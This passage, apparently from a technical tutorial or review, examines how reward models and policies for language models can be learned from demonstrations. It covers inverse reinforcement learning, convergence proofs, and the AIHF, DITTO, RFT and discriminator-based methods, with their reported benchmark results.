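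In the next round the samples consist almost entirely of A, so ten more steps lower A's reward and raise B's. The new policy produces A 51% of the time and B 43%. After the following round, A is back at 96%. The procedure keeps correcting the policy's errors from the previous round and swings back and forth without settling.

Smaller steps prevent this. Ten steps of size 0.1 on the same samples have the same total effect as one step of size 1, and they lead smoothly to the expert's distribution. Old samples do little harm as long as the reward has not changed much since the policy generated them.

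The same principle applies to a policy that is only partly trained. Early maximum-entropy algorithms solved the policy problem completely for every candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation for anything larger than a small, discrete problem. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) replaced this inner loop with a single policy update followed by a single reward update. They acknowledge that this can make training unstable, since the policy may stay far from the optimum for the current reward. They therefore let the policy learn on a faster timescale than the reward, so that it can keep up as the reward changes.

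Using only samples from the current policy can cause another problem when the reward is a neural network. All responses share the network's parameters, so an update can change the scores of responses that the policy no longer writes, and a bad response that lost its reward early on may regain it. Cai and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting. They guard against it with a replay buffer, a store of past expert and policy responses that they mix into the reward's training data. The second term of the gradient then averages over several generations of the policy, which departs from the formula but keeps training the reward to score old mistakes low.

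Problems also arise when the policy becomes good. In one version of their method, Cai and colleagues trained a critic to classify single answers as coming from the expert or the policy. Once the policy matches the expert, even the best critic does no better than chance, and they observed that using its random outputs as the reward for the next policy update made training unstable. The exact theory avoids this problem because it ends with a fixed reward that keeps the policy in place, which a noisy classifier that starts over with each answer does not provide.

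### Rewards that grow without limit

The ten-step example also shows that the objective has no maximum if developers try to train the reward to completion while the policy stays fixed. The objective is then the difference between two average rewards, and doubling every reward doubles that difference. Zeng and colleagues point out this problem in their tutorial and suggest passing each difference through log σ, which levels off when the difference is large.

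The full game does not have this defect as long as the policy is updated in response to the reward. Up to a constant, its objective is β times the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is bounded above because no probability can exceed one. The rewards can still diverge if the data contain only one response to a prompt, because making that response certain requires an infinite difference in reward, just as no finite weight for turns could fit the taxi driver who never turned.

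Li and colleagues illustrate this situation with one prompt, three possible responses and a uniform reference model. The only demonstration is the third response. SFT would eventually give that response 100% probability. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, IRL gives it a reward of R and the others 0, so its probability is

exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β))

The demonstrated response has a probability of 58% if R/β = 1 and 98.7% if R/β = 5. Li and colleagues present the probability left for other responses as an advantage of IRL over SFT, since the pretrained model may contain useful information that the demonstrations lack. This advantage depends entirely on the limit R. As R grows, the policy approaches the SFT solution, and without a limit IRL and SFT have the same optimum.

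Limiting the range of rewards helps preserve the pretrained model's habits, including its bad ones. If rewards span a range of at most R, π_r can make a response at most exp(R/β) times as probable as it was under π_ref. With rewards between 0 and 1, as with a classifier's probability, this factor is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 22,000 for β = 0.1. R/β has to be about 14 to make a response common if the reference model gives it once in a million times.

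Limiting the reward is easier to justify for real datasets than for the toy example, because one demonstration rarely shows that every other response is wrong. The professor's student, for example, could send many good apologies. Sharing parameters across all prompts also limits the reward network to some extent. If raising the reward of one apology also raises the reward of similar apologies, the policy does not have to concentrate on the exact wording in the dataset. How much this helps depends on which responses the network represents as similar.

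### What the convergence proofs guarantee

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues proved that their alternating algorithm converges. They believe this was the first such result for rewards that are not weighted sums of features. They consider a process that moves between states and gives a reward at each step, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Their policy maximises reward plus entropy instead of reward minus a KL penalty.

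They assume that, under any policy, the process can reach every state from every other, does not run in fixed cycles, and forgets its starting point exponentially fast. They also assume that the derivatives of the reward with respect to its parameters are bounded and change only gradually as the parameters change.

The proof tracks the gap between the current policy's soft values and those of the optimal policy for the current reward. Each policy update multiplies this gap by at most γ, and each reward update adds at most an amount proportional to the size of that update. If γ = 0.9 and each reward update adds no more than 0.01, the gap settles at or below 0.1. Smaller reward updates therefore keep the policy closer to the optimum, but the reward is learned more slowly.

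For a run of K iterations, the best compromise in the proof is a reward step proportional to 1/√K. The proof then bounds two averages over the run: the policy's distance from its optimum and the squared size of the gradient. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so reducing them tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations.

A small gradient means the algorithm is near a stationary point, where small changes in the reward no longer improve the likelihood much. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the taxi model and the three-response example, every stationary point is a global optimum, but this may not be true when the reward is a neural network.

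Zeng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots, with one recorded expert run for each. With a reward that depends on both state and action, the method reached between 80% and 98% of the expert's score, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 13%. They also learned a reward that depends only on the state from one four-legged robot and used it to train a disabled version of the same robot. The disabled robot scored 188, compared with 156 for the best earlier method and 320 for training on the true reward. A learned reward can therefore be useful beyond the situation in which the expert demonstrated the task, though it may lose much of its value. The poor results of behaviour cloning are less relevant to language models, which start from extensive pretraining and usually have thousands of demonstrations.

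The proof does not apply directly to text. A text never returns to an earlier prefix, so the first assumption fails unless a new prompt follows each finished response. The policy update in the proof also requires exact soft values for every state, which nobody can compute for a language model. Even for robots, Zeng and colleagues replaced this update with a few steps of an approximate reinforcement learning algorithm.

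Li and colleagues prove a result for language models that allows for old samples. After T rounds with K reward updates each, the smallest expected squared gradient during the run is at most a constant times

1/√(TK) + 1/T

They conclude that reusing samples biases the gradient but does not prevent convergence. Convergence does require T to grow, because the second term of the bound does not depend on K. With a single round, as in their own training of a separate reward model, the bound stays above a fixed value however many updates the reward receives, so the theorem cannot explain any good results from that training.

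The proof also assumes that the policy is optimal for the reward at the end of each round, and that response probabilities change smoothly and never fall below some positive minimum. With more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, this minimum cannot exceed 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. The constant in the bound contains the inverse of this minimum, so the theorem describes how the error shrinks in principle but gives no usable estimate of training time.

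Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not establish what the policy converges to. At a stationary point, the average of ∇r is the same for the expert and for π_r, so the policy matches the expert only in the ways the reward model is sensitive to. If the reward were just a learned weight times the response's length, training would stop once the average lengths matched, whatever the responses contained. A larger network can detect many more differences, but which ones it uses depends on its architecture, its pretraining and the samples it is trained on.

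## Demonstrations in place of preference labels

Each gradient step compares a demonstration with a response that the policy generated, much as RLHF compares a preferred response with a rejected one. Researchers therefore often train the reward model on these pairs as if a person had labelled the demonstration as preferred and the policy's response as rejected.

Demonstrations come without rejected responses, so, as Li and colleagues note in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, the Bradley–Terry model has no pairs to work on. The policy supplies the missing half of each pair. For a prompt x with demonstration y and own sample y′, the Bradley–Terry loss is

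−log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

In the professor's email example, y is the polite reply from the dataset. The sample y′ is whatever the policy writes for the same prompt, which may be the rude reply or another good apology. Software for training RLHF reward models can process these pairs unchanged. A developer can also make many pairs from one demonstration by sampling more responses, which takes computing time but no further human work.

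### How much one choice reveals

A demonstration is a choice from all possible responses, while a preference label is a choice between two. The same reward can explain both if the relative odds of two responses do not depend on what else the person could have chosen. Zeng and colleagues call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A preference label has two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit of information. A demonstration can convey far more. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, learning that the expert wrote that response conveys 100 bits. But most of those bits are about details that have little to do with quality, such as which excuse the writer thought of, how long the reply is, and whether it begins with "Dear" or "Hello". The information in a label is all about which response is better, which is what the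 developer wants to know.

A demonstration can show the lively reply that the user wanted, which a preference label cannot do if both responses in the pair are bland. Labels are better at isolating a particular fault. If two replies differ only by a false excuse in one of them, a single label shows that the excuse matters, but a demonstration without an excuse does not.

Pairing a demonstration with a sample from the policy adds no human judgement and no new information about the expert, because the demonstration is always treated as the winner. Ten samples make ten pairs, but all ten contain the same expert response. The samples do show how the policy's current writing differs from the expert's.

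### When the demonstration is not the better response

The loss makes sense even if nobody ever compared the two texts. Suppose we see texts a and b and know that the expert wrote one and the policy the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the expert wrote a is

p_E(a|x) π(b|x) / [p_E(a|x) π(b|x) + p_E(b|x) π(a|x)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(p_E/π) as the reward. The loss therefore trains the reward model to recognise the expert's text, with no assumption about how people judge quality. To interpret the reward as quality, we must assume that the expert writes better responses than the current policy on average, and that the differences between their responses are differences in quality.

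Zeng and colleagues call the substitution reasonable if the expert data are of high quality. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger assumption that no policy has a higher average reward than the expert. Neither assumption requires every demonstration to be better than every sample. For example, suppose that every response is either good or bad and that the expert writes a good one 70% of the time. The table shows how often a pair contains one good and one bad response, and what the reward model learns from the loss if it can distinguish the two.

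| Policy's good responses | Good demonstration, bad sample | Bad demonstration, good sample | Learned reward of good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 18% | +0.44 |
| 70% | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| 80% | 14% | 24% | −0.54 |

When the policy is worse than the expert, 18% of the pairs have the wrong winner, but more have the right one, so the reward is still higher for good responses. This only works if the reward model learns what good responses to different prompts have in common. A network that memorises individual demonstrations will also give mediocre demonstrations a high reward.

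When the policy is better than the expert, the same procedure rewards bad responses. A strong model can start out better than the expert if the demonstrations come from hurried or less able writers. The exact gradient has the same limit, because it also moves the policy toward p_E. Preference labels avoid this limit, because a labeller who recognises good responses would pick the good one from every mixed pair in the table, however good the policy became.

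Shaikh and colleagues give a condition under which their method beats the demonstrations. The best achievable value of true reward minus KL penalty must exceed the demonstrations' average reward by a margin that depends on the trained policy's distance from the optimum and from π_ref. This condition only rearranges the definitions, so it holds exactly when the policy beats the demonstrations, and checking it requires knowing the true reward. If the expert maximises average reward, as Shaikh and colleagues assume, a policy can at most beat a few demonstrations that happen to fall below the expert's usual standard.

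Prompts with many good answers are a problem for the second premise. Suppose an email can open with either of two acceptable greetings, and the expert chooses "Dear Professor" 90% of the time while the policy chooses it half the time. The learned reward for "Dear Professor" is then log 9, or about 2.2, higher than for the other greeting. This is five times the gap of 0.44 between good and bad responses in the first row of the table. If the two effects add, a bad reply that opens with "Dear Professor" scores higher than a good reply that doesn't.

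### What the logistic loss changes

The Bradley–Terry loss also changes the update itself. If the gap is r(x,y) − r(x,y′), a step that reduces the loss moves the reward model's parameters in the direction

σ(−gap) (∇r(x,y) − ∇r(x,y′))

The maximum-likelihood gradient has the same difference in parentheses but weights every pair equally. Here the weight is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.27 when the demonstration's reward is higher by 1, and 0.047 when it is higher by 3, so pairs that the reward model already separates well have almost no influence. When the demonstration's reward is lower by 3, the weight is 0.95. The reward model may be wrong about such a pair, or the demonstration may be mediocre and its low reward correct.

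The falling weight prevents the runaway rewards of the ten-step example, where the samples all came from the starting policy. With fixed samples, the logistic loss has a finite optimum as long as the expert and the policy each give some probability to every response:

r(x,y) = log [p_E(y|x) / π(y|x)] + c(x)

In that example, the expert gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and the reference model is uniform. With β = 1, fitting the reward fully to samples from the reference model makes π_r equal to the expert, so one round is enough in theory.

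A second round undoes this result. The policy now matches the expert, so a reward fitted from scratch is the same for every response. If the penalty is still measured against the original π_ref, the best policy under this constant reward is π_ref itself. Rounds that are each run to completion therefore alternate between the expert and the reference model.

Smaller policy updates can stop the alternation, but the policy does not settle at the expert. At a resting point, the reward must be optimal for the current policy, so r = log(p_E/π) + c(x). The policy must also be optimal for that reward, so with β = 1, π is proportional to π_ref exp(r). Substituting the first condition into the second makes π proportional to π_ref p_E/π, and therefore

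π(y|x) ∝ √(π_ref(y|x) p_E(y|x))

In the example, the probabilities are about 0.523, 0.279 and 0.198. The policy ends between the reference model and the expert, and the difference between any two rewards is half of what is needed to match the expert.

Continuing from the previous reward instead of starting again does not remove the problem. Suppose the policy matches the expert and the rewards have the values that keep it there. Demonstration A is then paired with sample C 7% of the time, and demonstration C is paired with sample A equally often. Under the maximum-likelihood gradient, these pairs cancel. The logistic loss instead gives the first pair a weight of 1/8, because A's reward is already 1.95 higher than C's, and the second pair a weight of 7/8. Together, the pairs lower A's reward and raise C's, which moves the policy away from the expert.

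The value of β now matters, because the logistic function fixes the unit of reward. In general, the resting point is proportional to π_ref^(β/(1 + β)) · p_E^(1/(1 + β)). With β = 0.1, this gives A 67%, B 21% and C 11%, close to the expert. But a single complete round with β = 0.1 produces A more than 99.99% of the time, so the policy has to move in small steps to reach the resting point.

A trained policy that falls between the expert and the reference model can be an advantage if there are few demonstrations and the reference model is good. A developer who wants to match the expert can use the current policy as π_ref in each round, as in SPIN, which learns its reward implicitly. With β = 1, the optimal policy for the fitted reward is then p_E in every round.

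These results assume that the expert and the policy sometimes write the same response. Long responses are almost never identical, so a large network can separate every training pair and reduce the loss further by widening the reward gaps. The weights slow this growth, but the loss alone does not limit it.

### Learning from demonstrations and labels together

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use demonstrations to supplement labels instead of replacing them. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), fits one reward to both kinds of data. It maximises

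w × average of log π_r(y|x) over demonstrations + average of log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) over labelled pairs

where y₁ is the preferred response in a labelled pair, y₂ is the rejected one and w sets the weight of the demonstrations. After each policy update, the reward model learns from a demonstration paired with an own sample and from a labelled pair. Only the labelled pair gets the logistic weight, although the later tutorial by Zeng and colleagues applies the logistic loss to both.

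The argument for AIHF is that the standard pipeline combines demonstrations and preference labels badly. SFT implicitly learns one reward from the demonstrations, RLHF learns another from the labels, and the final policy follows their sum. Suppose two responses are equally good and each appears in 50 demonstrations, but by chance six of ten labels favour the first. With β = 1, RLHF produces the first response 60% of the time, because it doesn't use the 100 demonstrations to correct the error in the labels. AIHF pools the data, in which 56 of 110 observations favour the first response, and produces it 51% of the time. Both percentages are the same if ten demonstrations are split six to four and 100 labels are split evenly.

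The comparison assumes that the goal is to reproduce how often people choose each response. If 60% of both the demonstrations and the labels favour the first response, AIHF produces it 60% of the time and RLHF 69%. RLHF counts the same preference twice, but this may be desirable if the first response really is better. Pooling also assumes that people write and judge according to the same reward and make equally large errors in both.

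In their main test on small models, Li and colleagues used 10,000 preferred responses from Anthropic's set of human comparisons as demonstrations. They trained a Pythia policy with 1 billion parameters and scored its output with a separate reward model. With 5,000 further labelled pairs, AIHF scored 1.17 and RLHF scored 0.71. With 10,000 pairs, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90, so AIHF with 5,000 pairs did better than RLHF with 10,000. No people judged the results, and the demonstrations still depended on preference labels, because a language model had written them and labellers had chosen them.

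They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,100 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. Its average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics rose from 59.5% to 64.8%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model, reached 63.2%. A simpler variant that adds the SFT loss on demonstrations to DPO reached 64.3%. Including the demonstrations therefore accounts for most of the advantage over DPO, and the explicit reward model adds at most half a percentage point.

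On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, adding demonstrations raised the average from 71.2% to 72.6%. For this test, the losing responses in the demonstration pairs came from the starting model. The gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. The chat scores fell slightly and the safety score hardly changed. Li and colleagues had warned that demonstrations alone reveal little about safety, where the exact boundary between permissible and impermissible behaviour matters.

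### A handful of examples from one person

If a user wants a model to write in their own style, the expert's habits are part of the target, so it no longer matters that the reward confuses style with quality. Shaikh and colleagues developed Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization (DITTO) for this purpose, using fewer than ten demonstrations. It begins with a short SFT run on the demonstrations and then repeats two steps:

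1. The current policy writes several responses to each demonstration's prompt.
2. DPO updates the policy on pairs that treat the demonstrations as better than these responses.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a response from the current policy, and 20% compare one with a response from an earlier policy. The other 10% compare responses from two policies and treat the later policy's response as better. Using this last group also requires assuming that the policy improves in every round, which Shaikh and colleagues do not guarantee. In one of their experiments, performance fell by 3.4% in the second round before rising again.

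Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles, using seven demonstrations from each. GPT-4 judged which of two generated texts was closer to the writer's own work. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, compared with 65% for SFT and 59% for GPT-4 with the same examples in its prompt. In a user study, 16 people each provided four demonstration emails, with GPT-4 drafts they could edit, and then compared outputs for new tasks. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, compared with 56% for SFT and 47% for GPT-4 with prompts the participants wrote themselves.

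Shaikh and colleagues also changed parts of the method, using the email and blog authors:

| Version of DITTO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs of later and earlier policies | 68.1% |
| No responses from earlier policies against demonstrations | 63.6% |
| All responses sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| π_ref updated in every round | 45.8% |

Fresh samples clearly helped, and replacing π_ref with the current policy hurt performance the most. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that updating π_ref leads to overfitting, which is consistent with the resting point derived above. With only seven texts, matching the expert exactly would mean reproducing those texts, and a fixed π_ref keeps the policy some distance from them.

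One of the paper's authors also compared the two kinds of data by providing four demonstrations and labelling 500 pairs of outputs from Mistral. DPO on the 500 labels did no better than DITTO on the four demonstrations. 500 labels were still not enough to match DITTO when the pairs came from a model that had already learned from the demonstrations. A likely reason is that a choice between two generic emails gives little information about a style that neither contains. The comparison is strong evidence about one person's style, but little evidence about tasks where typical samples already include good and bad responses.

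DITTO took 15 minutes on seven demonstrations, while SFT took two. The resulting models also lost some general ability, and often answered programming requests by claiming not to know how to write code. Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by switching off DITTO's added weights for other tasks.

### What the two kinds of data cost

The case for replacing preference labels with demonstrations also depends on what each costs. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce both for school mathematics, at $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) similarly estimates that synthetic demonstrations cost roughly one to two times as much as preference labels.

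Raghavendra and colleagues also tested how best to divide a budget between SFT and DPO. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, a larger share of labels usually helped. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Labels alone worked poorly, particularly in mathematics, where spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results by 15 to 20%. These comparisons assume that every example costs the same, and they use demonstrations only for imitation. They show that labels add something to SFT, but they don't test whether a reward learned from the demonstrations could have added the same.

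The choice between human and synthetic labels can affect value for money more than the choice between labels and demonstrations. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. Synthetic labels achieved high win rates for $200 to $400. Matching them on helpfulness with human labels took about a hundred times that budget, and human labels did not match them on summarisation at any budget tested.

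If a language model can judge the task, saving the cost of preference labels is a weak reason to use demonstrations instead. The case for demonstrations is stronger when they already exist and the judgement depends on one user's preferences. For example, a user's sent emails are already written, and a general-purpose model that has not seen them has little basis for deciding which of two drafts that user would have sent.

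## Separate reward models learned from demonstrations

DITTO uses its pairs to update the policy directly. A developer can instead use such pairs to train an explicit reward, a separate model that scores responses. The separate model takes more memory, but it can score any text. Researchers can therefore check it against human judgements or use it to choose among responses without changing the policy. The simplest explicit reward is a classifier that estimates whether the expert or the policy wrote a response. Ho and Ermon introduced this approach in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning, building on the adversarial networks that Goodfellow and others proposed in 2014.

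### Turning a classifier into a reward

The classifier, or discriminator, outputs a probability D(x,y) that the expert wrote response y. Training adjusts it to maximise

E[log D(x,y)] for y from p_E + E[log(1 − D(x,y))] for y from π

Each possible response contributes p_E log D + π log(1 − D) to this sum. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E/D = π/(1 − D), and therefore

D(x,y) = p_E(y|x) / [p_E(y|x) + π(y|x)]

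The discriminator estimates D, the probability that a response came from the expert rather than the policy. If the expert writes a response three times as often as the policy does, D is 75%. Training alternates between the discriminator, which learns to separate the current policy's samples from the demonstrations, and the policy, which is trained by reinforcement learning to write responses that the discriminator gives a high D.

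When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator gives every response a 50% probability of coming from the expert. Adversarial training can therefore end with a good policy but no reusable reward, unlike the maximum-entropy game.

There are several ways to turn D into a reward, and the choice determines which divergence from the expert the policy reduces. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, use

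log D − log(1 − D) = log [p_E(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The average of this reward over the policy's own samples is −KL(π || p_E), so maximising it minimises KL(π || p_E), whereas SFT minimises KL(p_E || π). The reward is also easy to compute, because log D − log(1 − D) is the raw score that a classifier usually converts to a probability with σ.

Another possible reward is −log(1 − D). The policy is then trained to lower the same objective that the discriminator is trained to raise. With the best discriminator, this objective equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p_E || m) and KL(π || m), where m = (p_E + π)/2 is the even mixture of the two distributions.

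Using log D alone leads to another divergence, KL(m || p_E). Its derivative with respect to π(y|x) is −½ log D plus a constant, so raising the average of log D lowers this divergence.

These results hold only if the developer retrains the discriminator after every small change to the policy. If the discriminator stays fixed and there is no KL penalty, the best policy under any of these rewards always gives the highest-scoring response.

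The Bradley–Terry loss on pairs also fits this scheme, because its ideal score is log(p_E/π) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training with the usual KL penalty then minimises KL(π || p_E) + β KL(π || π_ref). The solution is the compromise between the expert and the reference model derived in the previous section.

### Covering the expert's responses or concentrating on a few

All these divergences are zero when the policy matches the expert, so the choice between them matters only when the policy can't match the expert. Suppose the expert answers an email formally 60% of the time, in a friendly tone 38% and rudely 2%. A limited policy can either give all three replies equally often or give the formal one 96% of the time and the others 2% each. The table shows how far each policy is from the expert.

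| Training method or reward | Divergence | Even policy | Mostly formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, or reward D/(1 − D) | KL(p_E \|\| π) | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | KL(π \|\| p_E) | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| log D | KL(m \|\| p_E) | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The even policy, which covers everything the expert does but is rude a third of the time, scores better under SFT. The mostly formal policy, which almost never writes the friendly reply, scores better under the last two rewards. The two policies score nearly the same under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Concentrating on one kind of reply suits an assistant that needs only one good answer, but it is a disadvantage if the developer wants varied stories or wants to imitate many different writers realistically.

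The first row includes a reward because training a policy on D/(1 − D), which equals p_E/π, follows the same gradient as SFT when the discriminator is kept up to date. Whether a policy concentrates depends on how the developer converts D into a reward, as well as on whether the policy trains on its own samples.

### Reward-learning Fine-Tune

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT), the alternating algorithm from *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*. They fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on all 160,000 preferred responses from Anthropic's human comparisons, then selected 10,000 of those responses as demonstrations. They compared further SFT on these demonstrations with RFT, which trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on the demonstrations and the policy's own samples, then trained the policy on that reward with PPO.

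RFT's responses scored higher on average than those of the starting model and the model given further SFT. The scores came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model built to predict human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the same model had picked the 10,000 demonstrations. The experiment therefore suggests that RFT can learn to produce responses that a reward model scores highly from examples selected by that reward model. It is much weaker evidence that people would prefer those responses. The experiment also still relied on preference labels, because labellers had chosen the original responses.

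Li and colleagues also claim that a reward learned only from preferred responses can distinguish them from rejected ones. They tested this on pairs of preferred and rejected responses to new prompts. On average, the policy gave the rejected response a higher log-probability after SFT, but gave the preferred response a higher one after RFT.

This is indirect evidence about the reward, since the test used the policy's log-probabilities, not the reward model's scores. A response's log-probability is also a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to get lower values regardless of quality. A direct test would score both responses with the reward model and count how often the preferred one gets the higher score.

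Li and colleagues tested RFT only on the small Pythia models. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 59.47% to 61.03% in the average score on six benchmarks, came from applying the implicit variant, which has no separate reward model, to a 7-billion-parameter policy.

### Recognising the author or judging the response

A discriminator can perfectly distinguish demonstrations from the model's outputs without learning anything about quality. In the previous section, a harmless habit such as opening with "Dear Professor" could outweigh a real difference in quality. Sun and van der Schaar designed their method, alignment from demonstrations, around this problem. They argue that it arises because the expert is usually a person or a stronger model, whose verbs and formatting differ from those of the model being trained.

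Their remedy is to leave the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data:

1. Fine-tune the initial model π₀ on the demonstrations with SFT to obtain π_SFT.
2. Sample responses to the training prompts from both models.
3. Train a classifier with the samples from π_SFT as positives and those from π₀ as negatives.

The positives and negatives now come from two versions of the same model, so the classifier can learn only what SFT changed. Sun and van der Schaar expect these changes to have more to do with the quality of the text than with who wrote it. They expect the worst results from a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from SFT samples, because SFT has already removed much of the difference in quality and left the differences in style.

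The 2024 experiments used two sets of prompts from Anthropic's data, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote 25,600 demonstrations for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The policies were GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness, both very small by current standards.

To compare the rewards, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT policy generates N responses and the reward model picks one. This method uses only the ranking of the responses, so all the rewards computed from D above would pick the same response, since they all rise with D. A separate public reward model scored the responses picked by each reward, and the table gives the average scores for harmlessness.

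| What the reward model learned to separate | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT samples from initial samples | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 |
| Demonstrations from initial samples | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Demonstrations from SFT samples | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| Preferred from rejected responses | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 |

The SFT policy scored 1.79 without selection. Selecting outputs with either of the two rewards trained on demonstrations gave worse results, and selecting from more candidates made them worse still. The reward trained on SFT samples did better than the one trained on human preference labels.

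Source detection may not fully explain these results. A reward that detected only irrelevant features would have left the score near 1.79, but these rewards systematically picked more harmful responses. GPT-4's demonstrations scored only 1.70, slightly less than the SFT policy, so a classifier that correctly learned the difference in harmlessness between demonstrations and SFT samples would also have favoured the worse responses, as in the earlier example of a policy better than its expert. This explanation does not work for helpfulness, where the SFT policy scored below the demonstrations and the reward trained on SFT samples still did best.

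GPT-4 also compared the best-of-N responses with each other. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a response counted as better only if it won both times.

| Best-of-N with the reward from SFT samples, compared with | Task | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | Harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| SFT policy | Helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Best-of-N with the reward from preference labels | Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
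| Best-of-N with the reward from preference labels | Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The learned reward clearly improved on SFT in both tasks, but did slightly worse on helpfulness than a reward trained on preference labels. GPT-4 judged the responses and had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resemble its own. Best-of-N takes far more computation per answer than a single sample from the SFT policy.

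Sun and van der Schaar attribute the larger gain on helpfulness to SFT trying to cover all of the expert's responses. This does little damage when the task is to decline harmful requests, because there are relatively few ways to do so, but helpful answers vary much more. The gains come from a classifier trained only once, though, so the theory linking log D − log(1 − D) to KL(π || p_E) does not strictly apply.

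A formula describes more exactly what this reward does. Both models are available, so there is no need to estimate the ideal score, which is

r(x,y) = log [π_SFT(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Maximising this reward moves the policy further in the direction SFT moved it. For example, if SFT raises the share of harmless replies from 50% to 70%, training on this reward with π_SFT as the reference model and β = 1 would raise it to 84%. This training would also amplify any bad habit that SFT introduced. It cannot correct SFT's mistakes, because the reward contains no information from the demonstrations beyond what π_SFT has learned.

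Using the formula directly gave an average harmlessness score of 2.38 at N = 50. This is about the same as the classifier's 2.33, given the reported uncertainties of about 0.06 for the formula and 0.12 for the classifier. The classifier's practical advantage is that it avoids running two full language models to score each response.

### Repeating the rounds

RFT trained its reward model once. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng and colleagues retrained the reward model in every round so that it could learn from the improved policy's mistakes. They used the Bradley–Terry loss on new pairs, each consisting of a demonstration and a sample from the current policy.

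The first experiment applied the method to summarizing online posts. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters wrote 10,000 demonstrations, and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from them. After SFT, GPT-4o preferred the small model's summary to the large model's in 24% of comparisons, and the repeated rounds raised this to 33%. The reward model also became more accurate at predicting human preferences between summaries, although it had not trained on preference labels.

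Human preference labels still influenced the result, because the large model had been through RLHF. Its summaries reflected what labellers liked, and the small model's reward could recover some of those preferences. The experiment shows that demonstrations can pass preferences from one model to another, but not that ordinary human writing would work as well.

The second experiment used UltraChat dialogues as demonstrations. The policy and the reward model both started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT. To save memory, Zeng and colleagues replaced PPO with online DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. They tested the reward model on RewardBench, where random guessing scores 50%.

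| RewardBench category | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Difficult chat | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

The average of 69.8% is close to the 71.2% that Li, Zeng and colleagues reported in their AIHF study for a reward model trained on preference labels, although the two experiments are not directly comparable. Reward models learned from demonstrations can therefore rank responses to prompts that were not in their training data, which a good fit to the demonstrations would not show on its own.

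The new reward model does no better than guessing on safety, probably because each pair contains a helpful UltraChat answer and the policy's attempt at the same harmless request. Such pairs seldom show when a model should refuse, and training on them may have taught the reward model to prefer compliance. A developer who needs refusals would have to add demonstrations of them or use preference labels.

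The policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10, also rose, from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, which derives its reward from the policy instead of training a separate reward model, scored 6.16 after one round and 3.29 after two. The drop may partly reflect how Zeng and colleagues tuned SPIN, so the first-round comparison is more informative. It shows a small advantage for a separate reward model.

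The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 60.0% to 62.8%. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where the score rose from 43.0% to 53.3%. The score on school mathematics rose by only 1.4 percentage points, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.6 points.

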